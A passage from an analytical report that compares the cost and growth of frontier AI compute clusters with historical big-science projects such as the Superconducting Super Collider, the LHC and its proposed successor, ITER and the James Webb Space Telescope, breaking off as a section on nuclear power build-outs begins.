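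For now, the developers can expand faster than the industry that supplies them, because most AI chips are used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or running other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years, and their growth would then depend on how fast the whole sector expands.

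### What the cloud companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined plans for 2026 by about $90 billion between January and October, as Fitzgerald's compilation of their guidance shows:

| Company | Planned for 2026, as of January | Planned for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
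| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter was $78.7 billion, not all of it for AI. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65%.

Analysts' totals are often higher because they include more kinds of spending or more companies. *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a July estimate of nearly $800 billion by the data company FactSet, which includes customers' prepayments and finance leases, which are similar to purchases on credit. Epoch AI expected all companies' AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. The companies' own guidance is a better basis for a trend, though it is also a forecast. The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so they need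 to spend more than $200 billion in the last quarter to meet their guidance.

The four companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. That would be 37% more than the $730 billion for 2026, a slowdown from growth of about 70% a year since 2024, when they spent about $250 billion. Another year of 70% growth would bring the total to more than $1.2 trillion.

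### How many models one cluster can train

Colossus 2 can train many models, so its purchase price far exceeds the cost of training one. Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, and Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents could repeat that run in about a week at the same efficiency. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's ceiling for most of the Claude models released in 2026, would take about two days. A run that used the whole site for 100 days would account for about $2.2 billion of its yearly cost of ownership, which is equal to 6% of the purchase price.

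Developers need so many chips because final training runs use a small part of their compute. If half of OpenAI's compute serves customers and final runs take a tenth of the rest, they account for about 5% of the total. The same share of Anthropic's annual rate of nearly $40 billion would be about $2 billion for all its final runs together. Anthropic's actual share may be quite different, because it depends on how many customers the company has and how often it trains a new model.

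Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research and development took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These figures cover only one week, and the shares could shift a great deal when a large run starts or ends. Still, research that AI systems carry out themselves is a sizeable use of compute, and estimates based on a model's final run omit it.

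### Copies instead of one machine

Building a cluster carries different risks from building a collider or a telescope. A data centre consists of thousands of near-identical racks of chips in a row of similar buildings, and each building can start work while others are still under construction, whereas a ring-shaped collider can't run until the ring is closed. In September 2025, satellite images indicated that the first two buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were probably in full operation, although Epoch AI did not expect the campus to reach a gigawatt until the following July. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating about 150 days after its roof is finished.

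An owner who runs out of money or demand halfway through can therefore keep a smaller data centre that works. This makes a large cluster less risky than a scientific machine of the same price. It also makes the project easier to stop, because the owner doesn't have to write off the finished half.

The owner of a cluster can also change how it is used. xAI built Colossus 1, a site of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and used it for its own AI work. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. That is about two fifths of the estimated purchase price of Colossus 2, though Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. Hourly rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. Rents depend on demand, and could fall as quickly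 if developers needed fewer chips.

The chips also lose most of their economic value within a few years. If they lose 28% of their remaining value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, they keep 37% after three years and 19% after five. Google depreciates servers and network equipment over six years, and data centres over seven to 40. If the equipment lasts five years, the owner of a one-gigawatt site would have to spend nearly $5 billion a year on replacements to keep $24 billion worth of it in service.

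If capital spending on chips stopped growing now, the world's stock of computing power would still grow for years, because purchases would exceed retirements and each new chip would be faster than the one it replaced. Eventually most of the budget would go to replacing old equipment, and further growth in computing power would have to come from better chips.

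## Particle accelerators from the Superconducting Super Collider to the LHC and its proposed successor

Particle accelerators speed up particles such as protons and smash them into a target or each other. Higher collision energies can create heavier particles, so physicists have long measured the progress of accelerators by their energy. That energy rose exponentially for about sixty years, and then its growth slowed sharply, although the physicists who build accelerators still wanted larger ones.

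### The Livingston chart

In January 1932, Ernest Lawrence's first practical cyclotron, 32 centimetres across, accelerated protons to 1.22 million electronvolts, according to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018). The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is about 9 kilometres across and has accelerated protons to more than five million times that energy. The Livingston chart, named after the physicist Stanley Livingston, plots the energy of each new machine on a logarithmic scale against the year it opened.

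The chart has to put two kinds of machine on one scale. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, and only the remainder can create new particles. When two equal beams meet head-on, all of their energy is available. The chart therefore gives each collider the energy that a single beam would need to do the same job against a stationary target:

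equivalent beam energy ≈ (collision energy)² ÷ (2 × rest energy of a proton)

The LHC's design collision energy was 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and a proton's rest energy is 0.000938 TeV, which gives an equivalent fixed-target beam energy of about 100,000 TeV. Palmer and Gallardo, in *High Energy Colliders*, estimate that equivalent beam energy grew about 33-fold per decade over six decades, or tenfold every six to seven years. Equivalent beam energy rises with the square of collision energy, so collision energy grew by only √33, or about 5.7-fold, per decade.

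Palmer and Gallardo expected the LHC to start in 2005, which would have put it almost exactly on the trend. It circulated its first protons in 2008, broke down nine days later, and reached 13 TeV only in 2015. It reached 13.6 TeV in 2022, and in mid-2026 CERN shut it down until about 2030 for an upgrade. If the trend had continued from 2005, the record today would be about 550 TeV, forty times the actual record.

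The previous record holder was the Tevatron, at Fermilab near Chicago, which reached 1.8 TeV in the late 1980s. The LHC's 13 TeV was only seven times as much, while the old trend would have brought roughly a hundredfold increase over the same period. The Tevatron had been ahead of the trend, so the LHC could still have matched the trend in 2005. The trend therefore bent in the 1990s, when no machine exceeded the Tevatron's energy.

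Before the LHC opened, *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* sketched a series of machines that would continue the exponential growth in collider energy up to 1,000 TeV, given enough motivation and money. By 2014, *High-energy Particle Colliders* described progress as having slowed considerably. Record machines open so far apart that, for ten years or more, a single delay looks much like a lasting slowdown. AI training runs are much more frequent, but the lack of any known run costlier than Grok 4 makes it similarly hard to tell, over a shorter period, whether growth in training costs has slowed or the next record is just late.

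### Cheaper energy, costlier machines

Several technologies contributed to the exponential growth. The large proton machines of the 1950s and early 1960s mostly fired their beams at fixed targets. CERN approved the first proton collider in 1965 and started it in 1971, according to Débat public's *Retour d’expérience sur le LEP et le LHC* (2026), a history prepared for a French public consultation. Superconducting magnets, which carry large currents without electrical resistance, could bend faster particles around a ring of the same size. According to *Muon-Muon and other High Energy Colliders*, stronger magnets are why the energy of proton colliders rose faster than their length.

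Laboratories also reused existing accelerators. CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which opened in 1959, became the first stage of a larger accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron, which in turn feeds particles into the LHC.

In 2008 Swiss francs, the cost per billion electronvolts of collision energy fell 200-fold, from about 60 million francs for the Proton Synchrotron to 0.3 million for the LHC, according to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics*. The Proton Synchrotron's beam of about 25 billion electronvolts yielded only about 7 billion in a collision with a stationary proton, which puts its total cost at roughly 420 million francs. The LHC cost about 4.2 billion francs, ten times as much, for 2,000 times the collision energy.

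The 200-fold figure slightly overstates the improvement, because CERN did not have to dig a new tunnel for the LHC. Even so, it works out to about 11% more energy per franc each year over the 49 years between the two openings. AI chips have recently improved by 49% a year on the equivalent measure.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

In 1983, physicists at CERN discovered the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. Some Americans took this as a sign that Europe was taking the lead in the field. That year, the US Department of Energy dropped a troubled collider project in New York State and began work on a far larger one, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). It was designed to collide protons at 40 TeV, nearly three times the energy of the LHC, in a ring about 87 kilometres around beneath Texas. The Livingston trend did not reach 40 TeV until about 2011,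 so even a badly delayed SSC would have kept up with it.

The first cost estimate for the SSC was $3 billion, according to the Houston television station KHOU. It was $4.4 billion when the government approved the project in 1987, according to slides from JINR, a physics institute based in Russia. In 1989, a senior Energy Department official said the government would build the SSC for $5.9 billion or not at all. By the time the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the project a few years later, the official estimate was about $8.3 billion, plus $350 million a year for operation. In 1993, the energy secretary told Congress that the collider would cost just under $11 billion, and other figures from that year were as high as $11.8 billion. The estimate had grown at least 2.5-fold since 1987, while consumer prices had risen by only about a quarter.

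The House of Representatives voted 280 to 150 on 24 June 1993 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) in *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills still restored the project's full funding. On 19 October the House rejected an attempt to avoid a direct vote, then voted 282 to 143 to send the bill back with instructions to terminate the collider, according to AIP. President Clinton signed the resulting bill with regret. By then the country had spent more than $2 billion, including a contribution from Texas, and completed a fifth of the project. Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) reports that workers had dug 14 miles of tunnel, and that the $640 million in that year's bill would now pay for dismantling the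 project.

AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), an appraisal from the following week, lists cost growth first among the causes. Poor management made it worse. The project had no accounting system that could track its spending accurately, and the next firm estimate was not due until June 1994, so members of Congress had little reason to think the estimate would stay at $11 billion.

Critics also complained that other countries had promised little money. This may be partly because the SSC was meant to restore American leadership, which made it hard to sell to the countries the United States hoped to overtake. Some physicists opposed it too. The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson argued that particle physics was almost irrelevant to the rest of science, and opponents feared that the SSC would take money from other fields. Cancelling the SSC did not lead to more money for those fields, according to *October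 1993*, a history note from the American Physical Society.

The end of the Cold War, another common explanation, only partly explains the cancellation. National prestige probably counted for less after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and reducing the budget deficit counted for more. Of the 113 first-term members who voted in October, 81 voted against the collider. But the SSC's main rival had been Western Europe, and Congress kept funding the space station, which had many of the same problems. AIP notes in its appraisal that the station supported far more jobs, spread over more of the country. The tighter budget led Congress to look for something to cancel, but the SSC's cost growth, weak management and narrow political support better explain why it chose the collider.

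The SSC was never a large burden on the American economy. Its $640 million for the year was about 0.01% of GDP, roughly a fortieth of Apollo's peak-year share. Spending would have risen later in construction, but $11 billion over ten years would have averaged less than 0.02% of GDP. The project cost more than Congress would pay for particle physics, which was far less than the country could afford.

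### What the LHC cost

CERN's council approved the LHC in December 1994, 14 months after the House vote. The LHC would reuse the 27-kilometre tunnel and almost all the other infrastructure of the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP). The main new excavations were underground halls for two of the four large detectors, according to CERN's *Civil Engineering LHC Project*.

The LHC also went over budget. Its budget had no reserve for unexpected costs, and in 2001 CERN's managers revealed an overrun of 850 million francs, Physics Today reported. The accelerator itself had become about 20% more expensive. Canelli (2026) writes in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that CERN absorbed the cost partly by shedding about 800 permanent staff during construction, and that the United States contributed around half a billion dollars. Canelli, a physicist who represents Switzerland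 on CERN's council, thinks the LHC survived because its backers were willing to see it through. That is probably part of the reason, but its cost also rose much less than the SSC's.

Published prices for the LHC differ by a factor of about four, depending mainly on what they cover:

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accelerator only, as estimated in 2001 | CHF 3.1 billion |
| Accelerator, plus CERN's share of detectors and computing | CHF 4.3 billion |
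| The same, with the full cost of all detectors | about CHF 5.3 billion |
| Construction under US accounting, in 2014 dollars | $7–11 billion |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion |

The second figure comes from CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*, which lists CHF 3,756 million for the machine, CHF 493 million for CERN's share of the detectors and CHF 83 million for computing. The figure leaves out most of the detectors' cost because international collaborations paid that part separately. *Cost comparisons*, in CERN's staff magazine, gave a slightly higher total of CHF 4.6 billion, or about $4 billion.

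Lohn and Musser used $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson, as a yardstick in their 2022 forecast of AI training costs. Besides the collider itself, that figure covers the experiments, their computing and operating costs up to 2012, when physicists announced the discovery. The comparable AI figure would be the cost of buying a cluster plus several years of electricity, staff and research.

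### A cost model built on square roots

Vladimir Shiltsev, a physicist at Fermilab, compared 17 large accelerators, some built and some only designed, in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*. After converting their prices to US accounting and 2014 dollars, Shiltsev found that three quantities predicted the total cost to within about 30%:

cost ≈ α√(L ÷ 10 km) + β√(E ÷ 1 TeV) + γ√(P ÷ 100 MW)

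Here L is the total length of the tunnels, E is the collision energy and P is the electric power the site needs. The coefficients α and γ are both $2 billion. The coefficient β is $1 billion for ordinary magnets, $2 billion for superconducting magnets, and $8 billion or $10 billion for the cavities that push particles forward with radio waves. Those cavities are the main expense in long straight accelerators.

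The SSC had 87 kilometres of tunnel, superconducting magnets, a collision energy of 40 TeV and a power demand of about 100 megawatts:

2√8.7 + 2√40 + 2√1 ≈ 5.9 + 12.6 + 2.0 = $20.5 billion

Shiltsev's own conversion of the SSC's 1993 price gave $19 billion to $25 billion, so the model fits well. This is a weak test, because the SSC was one of the 17 machines used to derive the model.

The model also gives a rough value of $3.3 billion for the LHC's inherited tunnel. By the same model, an LHC built from scratch would have cost 3.3 + 7.5 + 1.3, or about $12 billion, compared with the $7–11 billion in the table. CERN did not save the full $3.3 billion, because it still had to dig the new halls, but it also saved money by reusing the older accelerators that feed the ring.

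The square roots mean that a machine twice as large costs less than twice as much. Shiltsev attributes this to the management, design, research and chain of smaller feeder accelerators that every accelerator needs, whatever its energy. The evidence for a square root is weaker for the power term, where Shiltsev's best fit was close to a straight proportion and the square root was a simplification. *Muon-Muon and other High Energy Colliders* found from an older sample that cost rose as the 0.85th power of length, which implies much smaller savings from size.

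At fixed prices, training an AI model with ten times the FLOP takes ten times the chip-hours and costs ten times as much. In Shiltsev's model, an accelerator with ten times the energy, tunnel length and power costs only 3.2 times as much. The Livingston trend of 5.7-fold growth in collision energy per decade would therefore have required the cost of the record machine to grow by √5.7, or 2.4-fold, per decade, which is about 9% a year after inflation. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier AI training runs grew 2.4-fold per year.

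Even 9% a year was too much for a field whose budget had stopped growing. Shiltsev put the world's particle physics budget at roughly $3 billion a year in 2014 and assumed it would stay near that level. If a third of it went to one machine for ten years, the machine could cost about $10 billion. The LHC fits within that limit, while the SSC would have cost about twice as much. A 100 TeV collider would fit only if it used a technology that cost less than a third as much as superconducting magnets, and the most promising candidates were at least 30 times too expensive.

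Skilled people were scarce too. Shiltsev estimated that the world had only 4,000 to 4,500 accelerator staff of all kinds, and that one proposed collider would need an average of 1,600 of them for eight years.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN's proposed successor to the LHC is a ring 91 kilometres around and about 200 metres underground. Its first machine, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles at up to 0.365 TeV. This is far below the LHC's energy, but the collisions are cleaner and would allow precise measurements of the Higgs boson. Electrons radiate more energy in tighter curves, so the ring has to be large (heise online, *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update*, 2026).

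A 100 TeV proton collider could later replace FCC-ee in the same tunnel. Under the schedule in *Comparative evaluation of future collider options* (2025), FCC-ee would run for 14 years, and replacing it would take another ten. If FCC-ee starts in about 2045, the proton collider would open around 2070. Had collider energies kept to the Livingston trend, they would have reached 100 TeV in about 2016.

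FCC-ee would cost CHF 15.3 billion (about $19 billion) with four detectors. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) puts civil engineering at CHF 6.2 billion and the collider and its booster at CHF 4.1 billion. The highest-energy stage would need a further CHF 1.3 billion of equipment. Construction would take about 15 years, so spending would average roughly CHF 1 billion a year. These figures exclude staff costs, and the total under US accounting could be twice as high.

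This price is also a harder test of Shiltsev's model, which evidently underestimated the machine's cost. In 2014 the model gave $10.4 billion for an early version. Adjusting for today's longer ring raises that only to $10.8 billion, or about $15 billion at current prices. CERN's estimate without the detectors is about $17 billion, even though it omits staff costs that the model includes.

CERN's council voted unanimously on 22 May 2026 to make FCC-ee the preferred next project, but did not approve its construction. The council asked CERN's management to find a workable way to pay for it, and CERN (2026) expects to be ready for a decision by 2028. If approved, construction would start in the early 2030s, according to Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026).

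Scientific American reported that Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said the existing budget could cover 65% of the cost. That would leave about CHF 5.4 billion to find. In *Regrouping for success*, Fountas (2026), the president of the CERN Council, writes that the European Commission's draft budget for 2028 to 2034 includes €3 billion for the project.

Private donors have pledged another €860 million, or about $1 billion. They include the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, and a fund set up by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. CERN says this is the first time private donors have agreed to support one of its flagship projects, and it describes the sums as potential contributions. The money would cover about 5% of the project's cost.

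Even if the European Union and the donors pay in full, CERN would still be about CHF 1.7 billion short. A reduced version with two detectors, less power and no highest-energy stage would save about 15%, or CHF 2.3 billion, which would close that gap. All of this depends on the member states maintaining their regular payments while defence and ageing populations strain their budgets. Germany, the largest contributor, has already questioned whether the project is affordable, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026).

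China has a design for a similar collider but left it out of its financial plan for 2026 to 2030. Its particle physicists hope to join FCC-ee instead, and will seek approval for their own machine again if CERN has not committed by 2029 to building FCC-ee.

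## ITER and the James Webb Space Telescope

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after its estimated cost grew about 2.5-fold. The estimates for ITER and the James Webb Space Telescope grew by more than that, but the governments funding them kept paying. Each is a single machine of a kind nobody had built before, which helps explain both the overruns and the decisions to continue.

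### ITER's estimates

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can yield ten times the heat put in, producing about 500 megawatts for 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating. Magnets will hold the fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, in a ring-shaped chamber as an extremely hot gas, or plasma. The plant will not generate electricity.

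The United States withdrew from ITER in 1998 because the design would have cost €10 billion, according to the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. The remaining partners revised the design and in 2001 estimated the cost at about €5 billion. The United States rejoined in 2003, and the members set up the project by treaty in 2006. In 2010, after the detailed design was finished, the estimate was about €15 billion.

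*ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats* (Kramer, 2016) reported an estimate of €18 billion to €22 billion. That covered only the work up to "first plasma", a brief test without tritium then planned for 2025. Outside reviewers cautioned that the plan had no reserve for unexpected costs and that some risks were bound to materialise. The pandemic later disrupted suppliers, cracks appeared in cooling pipes, and the French nuclear regulator halted assembly for a time in 2022. In 2024, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, presented a new plan that would cost a further €5 billion. He admitted that earlier planning had been "too optimistic", according to *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (Science|Business, 2024).

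Under the new plan, research will start in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. The nine-year slip in the first date overstates the delay, because ITER has dropped the 2025 test, which Barabaschi called "rather symbolic", and will start with a more complete machine. Deuterium-tritium operation, which matters more for ITER's purpose, slipped by four years.

### Why ITER has no single price

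None of these totals is a sum of actual bills. ITER's members supply about 90% of the machine as finished parts, according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). The EU is responsible for five elevenths of the construction, and the other six members are responsible for one eleventh each.

To divide the work, ITER's members gave each package of parts a fixed value. A member earns that value in credit as it completes the work, whatever it spends, according to *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) by Fusion for Energy, the agency that delivers the EU's share. If two members each deliver a magnet worth 100 credits, and one spends €100 million while the other spends €200 million, both have met the same obligation. Neither sum appears in ITER's central budget.

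Estimating ITER's total cost means scaling up one member's costs, and the result depends heavily on which member is used. The 2016 range relied on the EU's estimate of €6.6 billion for its own contributions. Scaling up the American estimate gave $49.5 billion, or €44 billion. ITER called that figure "highly inaccurate", partly because contracts cost much more in the United States and partly because the American estimate included a 50% reserve. An American share of one eleventh would be $4.5 billion of that total, but the full American estimate was $6.5 billion, which scales up to more than $70 billion.

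European estimates have since risen too. In 2018, the EU's auditors found that construction costs had grown by more than €5 billion, or 82%, since 2010, according to Research Professional News (2018). These figures fit the EU's €6.6 billion share rather than the €15 billion total. At the end of 2024, Fusion for Energy put the cost of meeting its obligations at €25.8 billion in 2024 prices, according to the European Court of Auditors. If every member spent as much per credit as the EU, the whole project would cost about €57 billion. This figure is rough because parts probably cost less in some countries outside the EU, and the EU pays a smaller share of operation (34%) than of construction (about 45%).

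The extra €5 billion in Barabaschi's figure has the same problem, because it may leave out much of what members spend on parts. The auditors expect contributions to the EU's share alone to rise by €4.2 billion, which would imply an increase of more than €9 billion for all members. When journalists asked Barabaschi for a new total in 2024, he declined to give one, citing the complexity of contributions in kind. Any comparison with the purchase cost of an AI cluster therefore has to use a wide range for ITER's cost, probably €20 billion to €60 billion.

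### ITER in 2026

Construction is now going well by the standard of the 2024 plan. In January, Barabaschi's slides, *ITER* (2026), reported a schedule index of 1.03 and a cost index of 1.15, meaning that the project had done 3% more work than planned and that each euro spent had bought work budgeted at €1.15. By July, workers had installed the sixth of the chamber's nine sections, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). In a June statement, ITER (2026) said that the French regulator had agreed to exempt the chamber from rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money. These results suggest that the latest plan is realistic, but they do not reverse any of the earlier cost growth.

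The members have not formally adopted the whole plan. Their council endorsed its overall approach in November 2024, according to ITER (2024). Fusion for Energy's *Decision of the Governing Board adopting the Single Programming Document* records that in 2025 the council let the project proceed with a first phase, which runs to the end of 2028. The council has also approved spending for that phase, but the spending still depends on national governments, according to Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*.

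The EU's auditors worry mainly about the later years. The new plan runs to 2059, but the treaty expires in 2042, and the council can extend it by only ten years. A French decree requires the reactor to be operating before April 2037, which leaves a margin of about three years. The auditors also doubt that the EU and France can sustain the higher contributions. The EU has already cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2021 to 2027 by €1.05 billion, or 19%.

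### The telescope's estimates and the attempt to end it

The James Webb Space Telescope observes infrared light from a point far beyond the Moon. Its mirror and the sunshield that keeps its instruments cold were too large for any rocket, so both had to unfold in space. The project began in the 1990s as the Next Generation Space Telescope. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) reports that by 2011 the estimated cost had grown to almost nine times NASA's 1999 projection, and the launch date had slipped by more than a decade.

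| Estimate made in | Life-cycle cost | Launch date |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | about $1 billion | before October 2008 |
| 2009 | $5.0 billion | June 2014 |
| 2011 | $8.8 billion | October 2018 |
| 2018 | $9.7 billion | March 2021 |

The 2009 figures are NASA's formal baseline, which follows from the changes listed in GAO's *Preliminary Observations on the Management of Space Telescopes*.

The baseline lasted little more than a year. At a Senate subcommittee's request, NASA commissioned an independent review led by John Casani of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In October 2010, his panel blamed poor budgeting and management rather than technical failure, and estimated that the telescope would cost about $6.5 billion even if it launched in 2015. According to the House Science Committee, NASA then notified Congress that the project had exceeded the limits for cost growth and delay. NASA approved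 the $8.8 billion plan in September 2011.

By then, the House subcommittee that funds NASA had proposed ending the project in its version of the 2012 budget. Congress kept the telescope in the final budget act but capped its development cost at $8 billion and required GAO to review the project every year. The $8.8 billion total included several hundred million dollars for operation, so the cap left almost no room for development costs to grow.

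Accounts from this period give very different percentages for the same overrun. *NASA Acknowledges James Webb Telescope Costs Will Delay Other Science Missions* reports that development costs had grown by 140% since 2009, from $2.58 billion to nearly $6.2 billion. SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Slams JWST, MSL Cost Overruns* applies the same 140% to the life-cycle cost, which had actually grown by 78%. The development percentage is higher because it excludes early design work and later operation.

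The 2011 plan held for several years, but in April 2018 hardware on the sunshield's cover came loose during testing. NASA moved the launch to March 2021 and raised the total to $9.7 billion, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019). The new plan exceeded the $8 billion cap on development costs, and Congress raised the cap instead of ending the project. The telescope launched on 25 December 2021. It cost NASA about $9.7 billion, 95% above the 2009 baseline and nearly ten times the 1999 projection (at least six times after inflation). Europe and Canada paid for their own contributions.

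### Why the cost kept rising

Cost estimates for ITER and the James Webb Space Telescope were largely guesses, because most of their parts had never been made before or had been made only in small amounts. ITER's most powerful magnets use a niobium-tin superconductor, of which the world had been producing about 15 tonnes a year. ITER's members needed almost 700 tonnes, or 47 years of output at that rate. Nine suppliers took about eight years to make it. Some of the ring-shaped magnets were too wide for public roads, so Europe built a factory for them on the site.

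ITER's parts depend closely on one another, so changing one requires changes to others. The 2024 plan changed the lining of ITER's chamber from beryllium to tungsten, which should make the plant safer and cheaper to run in the long term. But tungsten requires much more heating power, so ITER needs another 48 gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with microwaves. More than half of the blocks that support the lining already existed, so engineers had to change the thickness of the new panels to fit them.

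A fault in one part can also delay the rest. After inspectors found three leaks in one section of ITER's thermal shield, the project decided to replace all of the shield's cooling pipes. A half-built ITER or telescope cannot operate, whereas a half-built AI data centre can already earn money.

Testing is hard to shorten because engineers learn how the parts behave together only when they join them. GAO noted in 2018 that problems are most likely to appear, and schedules tend to slip, during integration and testing. Webb was especially difficult because NASA could not send astronauts to repair it. Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, had teams working on the telescope around the clock, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO*, but the schedule still had only six weeks of reserve left.

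A delay at this stage is expensive because the project has to keep paying its specialists. After the problem with the James Webb telescope's sunshield, the launch moved back by 21 to 24 months and the total cost rose by about $0.9 billion, or roughly $40 million for each month of delay. The new sunshield hardware would have been a small part of the cost.

The usual explanation for continuing with a project like this is the sunk-cost fallacy, which means letting money that is already gone influence a decision about the future. But even a government that ignores past spending may have good reason to continue. If an unfinished machine has no resale value, finishing it is worthwhile whenever

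value of the finished machine > current estimate − money already spent

Suppose a government approves a machine at $5 billion and has spent $4 billion when the estimate rises to $9 billion. Finishing it will cost another $5 billion, the same as the original estimate. If the machine was worth building then, it is still worth finishing, although its price has nearly doubled. The same thing can happen again after the next $4 billion is spent.

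This reasoning depends on an accurate estimate of the remaining cost, and contractors have an interest in keeping that estimate low. In 2015, GAO found that two of Webb's contractors, Northrop Grumman and Harris, were forecasting lower final costs than their own track records supported (*Case Study 25*).

American decisions about ITER fit this pattern. In 1998, before construction began, the United States left the project because of its €10 billion price. In 2016, when the estimate was roughly twice as high, a Senate committee voted to end American funding, but the United States is still a member. The Super Collider also fits, since Congress cancelled it when only a fifth of it had been built and about $9 billion remained to be spent.

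Some of the growth had causes other than being the first of its kind. Barabaschi also blames political compromises, rising requirements and a complicated organisation, and thinks ITER could have been faster and cheaper if members had avoided awkward divisions of the work and involved manufacturers in the design earlier. Casani's panel likewise thought Webb's managers could have avoided much of the trouble. Better management would probably have made both overruns smaller, but planners still could not have known in advance what the first part of its kind would cost. Overruns can still happen when several similar machines are built, as they have with nuclear reactors.

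### What the overruns did to the successors

Webb's overrun took money and time from other missions. NASA acknowledged in 2011 that it would have to delay some of them, and Congress ordered the yearly reviews partly because of concern about other high-priority missions, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope*.

The next large telescope was WFIRST, since renamed the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope. In 2010, American astronomers had made it their top priority for a large space mission, but it was still in early design in late 2017. Its preliminary cost was $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion, less than half of Webb's. The lower cost is only weak evidence that Webb had made NASA more cautious, because Roman is a different kind of telescope and uses a mirror that an American spy agency no longer needed. In 2021, the astronomers' next decadal survey recommended another great observatory for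 the 2040s, at an estimated $11 billion. Webb's overrun seems to have delayed its successors more than it reduced what astronomers were willing to ask for. NASA and Congress have not yet shown that they would pay for another telescope on that scale.

ITER's planned successor is DEMO, a demonstration reactor that is still being designed. In 2025, Fusion for Energy committed €727 million to building ITER and only €5 million to technology for ITER and DEMO. Delays in awarding contracts made the second figure unusually low, but even the original budget was only €17 million. ITER's delay may matter more to DEMO than ITER's cost, because DEMO's designers want to learn from a plasma that fusion itself keeps hot, and ITER will not produce one until 2039 at the earliest.

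European governments no longer plan to wait that long. On 2 December 2026, the EU published its first fusion strategy, which proposes a magnetic fusion pilot plant and a laser fusion test facility. According to the European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026), interested member states would pay for them. *欧盟发布首份核聚变能源战略* (张 and 朱, 2026) reports that both should open in the early 2030s, possibly before ITER, and that private companies would build most of the first commercial plants. The United Kingdom left Fusion for Energy in 2020 when it withdrew from the EU's nuclear programme, and in 2023 it decided to pursue its own fusion strategy instead of rejoining.

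Fusion funding in Europe is therefore spreading across several projects instead of going to one machine larger than ITER. It is hard to say how much the overrun contributed to this. Dozens of private fusion companies have appeared over the past decade, and many promise results sooner than ITER, so governments might have wanted alternatives even if ITER had kept to its budget.

Whether one overrun changes a field's long-term trend depends mostly on how the field's budget is changing. Suppose a field can spend $0.5 billion a year on its largest machine. A $5 billion machine takes ten years of funding. If the cost doubles, it takes twenty, and the successor has to wait an extra ten years. As with colliders, a gap that long is hard to distinguish from a change in the trend.

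If the same budget instead grew by 70% a year, as the capital expenditure of the four largest cloud companies has since 2024, the doubled cost would delay the successor by only a little over a year. An overrun of that size at one AI cluster would barely show in the trend, unless it led investors to cut other clusters' budgets.

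## Nuclear power build-outs in the United States and France

Nuclear power programmes are the closest of the historical cases to AI data centres because they involve building many similar plants, each of which earns money once it starts running. ITER and the Webb telescope are single machines that earn no revenue. In the United States, most of the money for nuclear power was private, as it is for AI data centres, since investor-owned utilities supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity. In France, a state-owned company built the fleet. The French reactors were developed from an American design, so comparing the two countries gives some idea of how much ownership matters.

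A reactor's fuel is cheap, but the reactor is expensive to build, so its owner has to raise most of the lifetime cost before selling any electricity.

### The American boom

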